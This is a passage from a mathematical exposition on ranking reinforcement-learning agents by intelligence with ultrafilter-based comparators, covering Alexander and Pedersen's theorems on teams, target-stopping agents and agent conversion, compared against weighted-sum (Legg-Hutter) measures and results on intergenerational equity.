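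If we include all the free ultrafilters, $P$ is at least as capable as $Q$ exactly when $P$ does at least as well as $Q$ in all but finitely many environments. A and B are incomparable. But C, which scores 2 wherever A scores 1, is now more capable than A, because it ranks higher under some free ultrafilters and lower under none. Under a single free ultrafilter, A and C may rank as equal, so giving up completeness removes one of the comparator's defects. An improvement in only finitely many environments still makes no difference.

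A smaller set of ultrafilters ranks more pairs of agents. For example, we could include only the free ultrafilters under which every set of environments with limiting frequency 1 is a winning bloc. These all rank $P$ above $Q$ exactly when $P$'s wins have limiting frequency 1. If $P$'s wins do not, the remaining environments overlap with every set of limiting frequency 1, so one of these ultrafilters makes them a winning bloc, as before.

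In both cases, we could have stated the rule without mentioning ultrafilters, and this is true in general. The sets that are winning blocs under every chosen ultrafilter form a filter, which alone determines the shared verdicts. Every filter that includes the cofinite sets arises in this way from some set of free ultrafilters. Choosing a filter directly has the advantage that we can often write it down.

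### The same dispute about future generations

Economists have had a similar argument about how to compare policies that affect all future generations. Each policy produces an infinite list of numbers, one for each generation's well-being, and the question is which of two lists is better. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) reviews the main answers. The standard one is discounting, which adds up the numbers with smaller weights for later generations.

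One of Lauwers' examples shows why someone might prefer a rule that ignores any finite beginning. If each generation cuts a forest at a sustainable rate, every generation gets 0.25. Alternatively, the first $n$ generations can get 0.1 each while the forest grows slightly, and the next $n$ can cut it at full capacity and get 1 each, after which the forest is gone and every later generation gets 0. With a suitable $n$, discounting gives the second plan a value of about 0.30, against 0.25 for the first. A free ultrafilter on the generations ranks the sustainable plan higher, because under the other plan all but finitely many generations get nothing. But it would also rank the sustainable plan higher if the alternative made the first billion generations immensely better off.

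Graciela Chichilnisky calls these two failings dictatorship of the present and dictatorship of the future. Lauwers describes her remedy, which adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the list's long-run behavior. In the example with 1000 points, averaging the weighted sum and the limit gives the first agent about 499.5 and the second 0.5, so the early scores count again.

The dispute about ultrafilters concerns rankings that treat generations equally. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) asks for a complete and transitive ranking of lists that give each generation's well-being as a number between 0 and 1. Exchanging the well-being of two generations must not affect the ranking, and a list that is better for every generation must rank higher. A ranking by free ultrafilter meets both conditions, because an exchange changes only two places in a list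 and a list that is better in every place always ranks higher.

Zame proved that every such ranking is non-measurable and that the ZF axioms with dependent choice do not imply that one exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a ranking and prove from the axioms that it meets the conditions. In their correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen show that these three results are correct but another theorem in the paper is false. The false theorem implied that any ranking of this kind would leave almost all pairs of lists tied. A free ultrafilter is a counterexample, because two lists chosen at random almost certainly differ in every place, so they can't tie.

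These results apply to agents. Let environment $n$ show the number $n$ and give $2^{-i}$ points if the agent's $i$th action is 1. An agent can earn any total between 0 and 1 by playing that total's binary digits, so every list that Zame considers is some agent's score list. The difficulty of describing a free ultrafilter therefore extends to every complete and transitive ranking of these agents that respects unanimous wins and is indifferent to exchanging an agent's scores in two environments. Weighted sums with unequal weights avoid this difficulty because such an exchange can change the sum.

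Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In the version for lists of zeros and ones, he requires one list to rank above another if it is better for infinitely many generations and worse for none. Alexander's comparator does not meet this requirement, as the possible tie between A and C shows, so Lauwers's result does not cover it. *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice* (2024) notes that a free ultrafilter on the natural numbers is enough to produce a strongly equitable ranking, but ZF with dependent choice is not.

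Lauwers concludes from the impossibility that debate over how to weigh the distant future, which he considers an ethical question, should include only rules that someone can write down. He would give up completeness to keep to such rules. One of the rules he describes compares running totals at regular intervals. When it is applied to agents, $P$ is at least as capable as $Q$ if, for some fixed $k$, $P$'s total over the first $k$, $2k$, $3k$, … environments is at least as high as $Q$'s at all but finitely many of these points.

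This rule gives sensible results for the agents above. A and B tie because their running totals are equal after every second environment, and C ranks above both. X, Y and Z tie because their totals are equal after every third environment. The all-rounder ranks above the two specialists. Some pairs remain unranked, such as the two agents whose wins come in longer and longer blocks, because the lead keeps switching between them. The rule also adds up scores from different environments, so its verdicts depend on the scale of each environment's rewards. Alexander's comparator avoids this dependence on scale because its verdicts depend only on which agent wins in each environment. Lauwers' rule also depends on the order of the list.

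A free ultrafilter can make this rule complete as well. We rank $P$ above $Q$ if the points at which $P$'s running total is higher form a winning bloc. This ranking always puts C above A. It also puts any agent above one that the agent dominates, because the dominating agent keeps a lead gained in one environment in every later total. Lauwers nevertheless considers such a ranking irrelevant in practice, since it depends on an ultrafilter that nobody can describe.

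Alexander and Pedersen similarly concede that they cannot explicitly use their own comparators to compare individual agents in a nontrivial way. They accept this because they want general results about agents, and a result that holds for every ultrafilter does not require choosing one.

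## Results that hold for every ultrafilter

Alexander wanted general theorems that use a fact about one agent's intelligence to infer something about a modified version of that agent. One question of this kind is whether a team improves when its members do. He calls Elo ratings infinitely more practical than his comparators, but doubts that anyone could prove interesting theorems of this kind about them, because a chess player's rating depends on the order of the results and on the opponents' earlier games. He describes his theorems as humble and few, though he believes they are the first of their kind for reinforcement-learning agents.

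### Better members make a better team

Alexander writes $P \oplus Q$ for the team of agents $P$ and $Q$ that acts as $P$ for the whole run if the first observation is an even number and as $Q$ if it is odd. He proves that if $P$ ranks above $P'$ and $Q$ ranks above $Q'$, then $P \oplus Q$ ranks above $P' \oplus Q'$.

The environment moves first, so its first observation does not depend on the agent. Either the environments with an even first observation are a winning bloc, or those with an odd one are. Suppose the even ones are. $P$ outperforms $P'$ throughout some winning bloc, and the environments in both blocs form a winning bloc too. In each of these, $P \oplus Q$ acts as $P$ does and $P' \oplus Q'$ acts as $P'$ does, so $P \oplus Q$ earns more than $P' \oplus Q'$. If the odd ones are a winning bloc, the same argument works with $Q$ and $Q'$.

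The proof uses only one of the two assumptions. If the even environments are a winning bloc, how $Q$ compares with $Q'$ doesn't matter, because the team's results in the odd environments don't affect its rank.

### A team always ties with one of its members

Alexander also considers teams that delay choosing which member to follow. As long as $P$ and $Q$ would take the same action, the team takes it. When they first disagree, a fixed rule selects one of the two agents based on the rewards and observations so far, and the team follows that agent for the rest of the run. The team $P \oplus Q$ is a special case in which the rule uses only the first observation.

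Every team of this kind ties with at least one of its members. In any environment, the team acts exactly like either $P$ or $Q$ from beginning to end, because before the choice it does what both would do. Let $S$ be the set of environments in which it acts like $P$. If $S$ is a winning bloc, the team ties with $P$. Otherwise the complement of $S$ is a winning bloc, and the team ties with $Q$.

This is hard to accept when the members have different strengths. Of the two specialists described earlier, one scores 10 in every even-numbered environment and 0 in every odd-numbered one, and the other does the reverse. A team that uses the even specialist in even environments and the odd specialist in odd ones scores 10 everywhere. But if the even numbers are a winning bloc, the team is only as capable as the even specialist, which fails in half of the environments. If the odd numbers are a winning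 bloc, the team ties with the odd specialist. A team that always uses the wrong specialist scores 0 everywhere and ties with whichever specialist ranks lower.

Only a team with infinitely many members can avoid tying with one of them. Suppose a million specialists each succeed only in the environments whose numbers leave a particular remainder when divided by a million, so that together they succeed everywhere. One of the million remainder classes is a winning bloc, so the team ties with the specialist for that class, even though that specialist fails in all the others. By contrast, the agent that repeats the number shown to it is a team of all the constant agents, because in environment $n$ it acts like the agent that always plays $n$. It ranks above every constant agent under every free ultrafilter.

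Alexander explains the result by comparing it to the American election of 1860. If Lincoln would win, so would a candidate who looks like Lincoln to Lincoln's voters, no matter how he looks to Douglas's supporters. The comparison makes the theorem easier to understand but not much easier to accept as a fact about intelligence, because a team that knows which specialist to send seems more capable than either specialist alone.

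The theorem also depends on the team acting as a single member throughout each environment. Suppose an environment gives one point for a task on turn 1 and one point for a different task on turn 2, and $P$ can do only the first task and $Q$ only the second. A team that lets $P$ act on turn 1 and $Q$ on turn 2 scores 2, while each member alone scores 1. If every environment in the list is like this, the team ranks above both members under every ultrafilter. Alexander found no theorems for other kinds of teamwork, and suggests that this may be because real intelligence is less monolithic than his comparators.

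We could avoid the forced tie by giving up completeness and using only the verdicts that all free ultrafilters share, as in the previous section. The specialists' team is then more capable than either specialist. But replacing both members of a team with more capable ones no longer guarantees a more capable team. Let $P$ score 1 only in the odd environments and $Q$ score 1 only in the even ones, and let $P'$ and $Q'$ score 0 everywhere. Then $P$ is more capable than $P'$, and $Q$ is more capable than $Q'$. However, $P \oplus Q$ uses $P$ in the even environments and $Q$ in the odd ones, so it scores 0 everywhere, as does $P' \oplus Q'$.

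### Teams that choose later

Alexander needs a stronger assumption for teams that put off the choice. If $P$ and $Q$ each rank above both $P'$ and $Q'$, and both teams use the same rule for settling disagreements, then the team of $P$ and $Q$ ranks above the team of $P'$ and $Q'$. This follows because each team ties with one of its members.

Alexander says only that more general teams seem to require more demanding assumptions. A small example confirms that the weaker assumption is not enough. Let every environment in the list pay according to the agent's first two actions, and let the agents always play as follows:

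| Agent | First action | Second action | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P'$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $P$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $Q'$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $Q$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |

$P$ outscores $P'$ and $Q$ outscores $Q'$ in every environment. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ form one team, $P'$ and $Q'$ form another, and each team follows its first member if the two disagree on the first turn and its second member if they disagree only later. $P$ and $Q$ disagree on the first turn, so their team follows $P$ and scores 2. $P'$ and $Q'$ disagree only on the second turn, so their team follows $Q'$ and scores 3. The team with the better members is therefore worse under every ultrafilter. This cannot happen when both teams choose by the first observation, because they then choose corresponding members in every environment.

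### Agents that stop at a target

Alexander's other theorems concern agents that stop trying once they have earned enough. For an agent $P$ and a target $r$, let $P_r$ be the agent that acts like $P$ until its rewards add up to at least $r$, and then plays action 0 forever. Alexander treats action 0 as skipping a turn and assumes that skipping always earns 0. For the first theorem, he also assumes that no single reward is larger than 1.

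Under these conditions, suppose that $P$ ranks above $Q$ and that $Q_r$ ties with $Q$, so $Q$ would lose nothing by stopping at $r$. Then $P_{r+1}$ also ranks above $Q$, which means $P$ can stop once it has earned $r + 1$ and still beat $Q$.

To see why, consider the environments in which $Q_r$ earns the same as $Q$ and $P$ outperforms $Q$. These environments form a winning bloc because they are the intersection of two winning blocs. If $Q_r$ reaches its target, its previous total was below $r$ and the latest reward was at most 1, so its final total is below $r + 1$. If it never reaches the target, its total is at most $r$. Either way, $Q_r$ earns less than $r + 1$, and so does $Q$, which earns the same. If $P$ never reaches $r + 1$, $P_{r+1}$ behaves exactly like $P$ and beats $Q$. If $P$ reaches $r + 1$, $P_{r+1}$ stops with at least that much, which is more than $Q$ has.

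The extra point is needed because an agent can overshoot its target. Suppose that on each of the first two turns, action 1 earns 0.9 and action 2 earns 1, and that later turns earn nothing. $Q$ always plays 1 and $P$ always plays 2, so $Q$ earns 1.8 and $P$ earns 2. With a target of 1, $Q_1$ continues after its first 0.9 and also finishes with 1.8. But $P_1$ stops after its first turn with 1 point and loses to $Q$, while $P_2$ earns 2 and wins.

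Alexander states the theorem for any real number $r$, but it holds in general only for positive $r$. For example, suppose every environment begins with a reward of 0, $Q$ always skips, and $P$ later earns a point. With $r = -1$, the agent $Q_{-1}$ stops at once, so it ties with $Q$, which always skips anyway. But $P_0$ also stops at once, because its total is already 0, so it ties with $Q$ instead of ranking above it. The theorem can also fail at $r = 0$ if the first reward is 1.

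For the remaining theorem, he drops the limit on single rewards but assumes that no rewards are negative. An agent $P$ then never ranks below $P_r$, whatever the target, because $P$ can only gain after $P_r$ stops. The same result holds under any rule that never ranks an agent below one it dominates, including the Legg-Hutter measure restricted to environments where skipping earns nothing.

Without the theorem's assumption, an agent can score higher by stopping early. If an environment gives 1 point for the first move and takes away 5 for the second, an agent that makes both moves ends with −4, while the version that stops at 1 point keeps it. Alexander says that working on this proof led him to his point about risk aversion, and he offers this as a precedent for how proving general theorems might lead to insights about intelligence.

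### What is true in each environment

All of these theorems hold because the environments that rank a finite group of agents exactly as the comparator does form a winning bloc. So if a statement about how finitely many agents compare is true in every environment on the list, it is also true of the comparator's overall ranking. The theorems extend two facts about single environments to infinitely many. In any one environment, a team acts like one of its members, and an agent that has already earned more than its opponent can stop.

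Holding for every ultrafilter makes the theorems reliable, but it limits what they can show about intelligence. They hold even for a principal ultrafilter, which compares agents by their results in a single environment, such as one game of chess. Since the theorems don't depend on success across many environments, they give no reason to think that the comparator measures general ability. A weighted sum can violate the theorems because it combines results from different environments.

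### Weighted sums and Alexander's questions

Suppose the even-numbered environments together have half of the total weight and the odd-numbered ones have the other half. Four agents and their teams score as follows:

| Agent | In even environments | In odd environments | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $Q$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $P'$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| $Q'$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
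| $P \oplus Q$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $P' \oplus Q'$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

$P$ and $Q$ each score ten times as much as $P'$ and $Q'$, but their team scores nothing, because each acts in exactly the environments where it scores nothing. Alexander describes a similar case in words to show that his theorem about better members depends on ignoring margins. No ultrafilter ranks the four agents as the weights do, because $P'$ ranks above $P$ if the even numbers are a winning bloc, and $Q'$ ranks above $Q$ if the odd numbers are.

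When environments are weighted, a team also doesn't have to tie with one of its members. If $P$ and $Q$ exchange roles, so that each acts where it succeeds, their team scores 1, twice what either scores alone. This seems a clear advantage over the ultrafilter comparator, but Alexander points out that the difference can be small for some versions of the Legg-Hutter measure. One could design a reference machine on which environments with an odd first observation need very long programs. Those environments would then have almost no weight, and $P \oplus Q$ would score about the same as $P$.

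Alexander leaves open whether his theorems about teams also hold for the Legg-Hutter measure. He asks whether $P \oplus Q$ must outscore $P' \oplus Q'$ if $P$ outscores $P'$ and $Q$ outscores $Q'$, and whether it must if $P$ and $Q$ each outscore both $P'$ and $Q'$. The agents in the table meet even the second, stronger condition, so the table suggests that both answers are no. But it doesn't settle either question, because the even and odd environments may not have equal weight in the full measure.

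The example can be adapted to any weights. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is the usual weighted sum of its rewards across environments, and it splits into an even part, from runs that begin with an even observation, and an odd part, from runs that begin with an odd one. The two parts are independent because an agent can follow unrelated rules in the two kinds of run. The score of $P \oplus Q$ is the even part of $P$'s score plus the odd part of $Q$'s.

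Let $a$ be the difference in score between a better and a worse way of behaving after an even first observation, and let $b$ be the difference between two such ways after an odd one. We also need agents that use the better way only with a small probability $t$. Legg and Hutter allow agents to act at random, so an agent can toss a biased coin at the start and commit to one way of behaving for the whole run. Its expected score then lies between the scores of the better and worse ways, at a point determined by $t$. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* uses an agent of this type, with a fair coin, in an informal argument about negative scores.

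| Agent | After an even observation | After an odd observation | Score above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | worse | better | $b$ |
| $Q$ | better | worse | $a$ |
| $P'$ | better with probability $t$ | worse | $ta$ |
| $Q'$ | worse | better with probability $t$ | $tb$ |
| $P \oplus Q$ | worse | worse | $0$ |
| $P' \oplus Q'$ | better with probability $t$ | better with probability $t$ | $ta + tb$ |

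The minimum here is the score of an agent that behaves in the worse way after both kinds of observation. If $t$ is small enough, $ta$ and $tb$ are each smaller than both $a$ and $b$, so $P$ and $Q$ each outscore both $P'$ and $Q'$. But $P \oplus Q$ scores less than $P' \oplus Q'$.

The answer to both questions is therefore no, whichever reference machine we use, as long as $a$ and $b$ can be positive. They can be unless the measure gives the same score to every way of behaving after an even first observation, or to every way of behaving after an odd one. Such a measure would ignore everything an agent does in one of the two cases. Alexander asks the same question about teams that put off the choice, again assuming that $P$ and $Q$ each outscore both rivals. The answer is again no, because $P \oplus Q$ is one of those teams.

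Alexander also asks about agents that stop early, for a version of the measure restricted to environments where skipping earns nothing and no reward exceeds 1. For positive $r$, the answer is trivially yes, because Legg and Hutter do not allow a total reward above 1, so an agent with a target of $r + 1$ never reaches it and never stops. He raises all these questions again for two other proposals, one by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe and one by Bill Hibbard. The argument about even and odd observations does not cover either proposal.

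### Moving agents between versions of reinforcement learning

Researchers define reinforcement learning in different ways. In some versions the environment moves first, and in others the agent does. An agent built for one version has to be converted before it can be used in another. Alexander and Pedersen imagine a laboratory that publishes agents for one version and a factory that converts them for another. When the laboratory announces an agent that is better than all its earlier ones, the people at the factory want to know whether it will still be better after conversion.

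Suppose that environments move first in the laboratory and agents move first in the factory. Alexander and Pedersen convert a laboratory agent $P$ into a factory agent $P^*$ by feeding it a blank percept, which consists of a reward of 0 and a default observation, and then letting it act as usual. We can also convert a factory environment $e$ into a laboratory environment $e_*$ by having it issue a blank percept first and then behave as before. $P$ then takes the same actions and earns the same total reward in $e_*$ as $P^*$ does in $e$.

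More generally, we need a conversion of agents in one direction and of environments in the other, such that for any agents $P$ and $Q$ and any of the factory's environments $e$,

$$P \text{ does at least as well as } Q \text{ in } e_* \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P^* \text{ does at least as well as } Q^* \text{ in } e.$$

Alexander and Pedersen prove that whenever such a pair of conversions exists, every ultrafilter comparator for the factory's agents has a matching comparator for the laboratory's agents, and converting the agents does not change the results of the comparison.

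We define the matching ultrafilter by making a set $X$ of the laboratory's environments a winning bloc if the factory's environments that convert into members of $X$ are a winning bloc for the factory. The laboratory's winning blocs satisfy all four conditions for an ultrafilter because the factory's do. Now let $X$ be the set of the laboratory's environments in which $P$ does at least as well as $Q$. The factory's environments that convert into members of $X$ are exactly those in which $P^*$ does at least as well as $Q^*$, so one set is a winning bloc exactly when the other is. In their 2021 version, Alexander and Pedersen started with a collection that looks smaller and extended it to this ultrafilter with the ultrafilter lemma, but that collection is already the whole ultrafilter.

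The guarantee is less useful to the factory because it starts from the factory's comparator. The laboratory may measure its agents with a different ultrafilter, and an improvement by that measure can vanish or become a loss after conversion. With the blank percept, for example, the matching ultrafilter always makes the environments that begin with a blank percept a winning bloc, so an improvement that appears only in other environments doesn't count.

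Although Alexander and Pedersen doubted it, weighted sums are tractable enough for such results when the conversion keeps every total the same, as the blank percept does. If we give each of the laboratory's environments the combined weight of all the factory's environments that convert into it, every agent has the same weighted score before and after conversion. The new weights need not come from the Kolmogorov complexities of any reference machine, so this does not show that conversion preserves the Legg-Hutter measure itself.

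Preserving comparisons is also weaker than preserving ability. Alexander and Pedersen consider how to adapt agents that move first to settings where the environment moves first. One option is to discard the initial percept, but they call this a trap, because the first observation might be a key for decrypting all later messages. They prefer to delay everything by one turn, so that the agent always acts without seeing the latest percept. This preserves comparisons if we delay the environments' responses in the same way. But in the numbered environments, a delayed agent must choose its first action before it sees the number, so it gets the same score in all of them. The comparator may still rank the delayed agents correctly against each other, although none of them can do what the numbered environments reward.

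### When a free ultrafilter becomes principal

In the 2021 version, different environments had to remain different after conversion. Alexander and Pedersen dropped this requirement in the revised paper, and without it a free ultrafilter can become principal. One of the laboratory's environments is a winning bloc by itself exactly when the factory's environments that convert into it form a winning bloc. If the conversion is one-to-one, at most one environment converts into it, so a free ultrafilter stays free. If infinitely many environments convert into the same one, some free ultrafilter makes them a winning bloc, and the laboratory's matching ultrafilter is principal.

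A natural conversion can turn infinitely many environments into one. The factory could have the laboratory's agent open with action 0 and treat the environment's response as its first percept, instead of feeding it a blank percept. The converted environment then starts from the point after action 0. If infinitely many environments all play the same game of chess after action 0 but give different rewards after action 1, they all convert to that game of chess.

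If these environments are a winning bloc for the factory, the laboratory's matching comparator ranks every agent by that one game. The conversion does not change the outcome of any comparison, however, since every converted agent opens with action 0 and the factory's free ultrafilter therefore already ranked the converted agents by the same game. As with the copies of one environment in the previous section, using a free ultrafilter did not prevent a single task from deciding every comparison.

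### Twisted agents

The 2021 version also contained an impossibility theorem, which the revised paper omits. For any agent $P$ in the setting where environments move first, Alexander and Pedersen define a twisted agent. It acts exactly like $P$ if the first percept is blank. Otherwise it acts as $P$ would if the sign of every reward were reversed, so it pursues punishments as skillfully as $P$ pursues rewards. If $P$ is very capable, one would expect the twisted agent to rank lower.

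After conversion with a blank percept, an agent $P$ and its twisted version are the same agent, because the converted agents never see any other first percept. So if this conversion preserves all of a comparator's verdicts, the comparator must rank every agent as equal to its twisted version.

Alexander and Pedersen took the theorem to suggest that counterintuitive comparators are unavoidable for anyone who wants comparisons to stay the same when agents are converted. This seems too strong. The proof doesn't use ultrafilters and also applies to weighted sums, but it covers only one way of converting agents, which happens to make different agents identical.

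Opening with action 0 avoids the problem. Suppose an environment gives 0.1 points for that opening and then 1 more point if the next action is 1. Let $P$ play 1 if its first reward is positive and 0 otherwise. After conversion, $P$ first receives 0.1 points, then plays 1 and gets the extra point. The twisted agent reacts as if it had lost 0.1 points, so it plays 0 and gets nothing more. A comparator for which such environments are a winning bloc ranks $P$ higher both before and after conversion. The fixed opening may be a bad move in some environments, but any deterministic agent that moves first must open with a fixed action because it has not observed anything yet.

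### Deterministic and stochastic versions

In the revised paper, Alexander and Pedersen ask whether agents can move between versions that differ in where they allow chance. Agents can be deterministic or stochastic, and so can environments, which gives four versions and twelve ways to move from one to another. They find that five of the twelve are possible:

| From | To deterministic agents and environments | To deterministic agents, stochastic environments | To stochastic agents, deterministic environments | To stochastic agents and environments |
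|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic agents and environments | – | no | yes | no |
| Deterministic agents, stochastic environments | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Stochastic agents, deterministic environments | no | no | – | no |
| Stochastic agents and environments | no | no | yes | – |

The five possible moves require no changes to agents or environments. A deterministic agent is a special case of a stochastic one, which takes each of its actions with probability 1, and the same is true of environments. Each move uses the old version's agents in the new version and the new version's environments in the old one. If the old version has deterministic agents and stochastic environments, its agents fit into any new version, and any new version's environments fit into it. If the new version has stochastic agents and deterministic environments, agents from any old version fit into it, and its environments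 fit into any old version.

Because the environments don't change, the conversion is one-to-one and free ultrafilters stay free. But the matching comparator may ignore many of the old version's environments. If agents move from a version with stochastic environments to one with only deterministic environments, the deterministic ones become a winning bloc in the old version, so how well an agent performs in stochastic environments doesn't affect its rank.

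Alexander and Pedersen's proofs that the other seven moves are impossible require whole-number rewards. With such rewards, any finite total that a deterministic agent earns in a deterministic environment is a whole number, whereas a single coin toss can produce an expected total of ½. If rewards could be fractions, a deterministic environment could also give a total reward of ½.

The preservation theorem's condition is not enough to rule out these seven moves. We could convert every agent into the same agent, and every environment into one that never gives any reward. Every comparison would then be a tie on both sides, and the condition would hold. Alexander and Pedersen's impossibility proof also compares one agent's results in two different environments, while the condition covers only two agents in the same environment. The seven negative results therefore require a stricter definition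 of conversion than the preservation theorem does. A stricter definition is clearly desirable anyway, because a conversion that turns every agent into the same one is useless to the factory.
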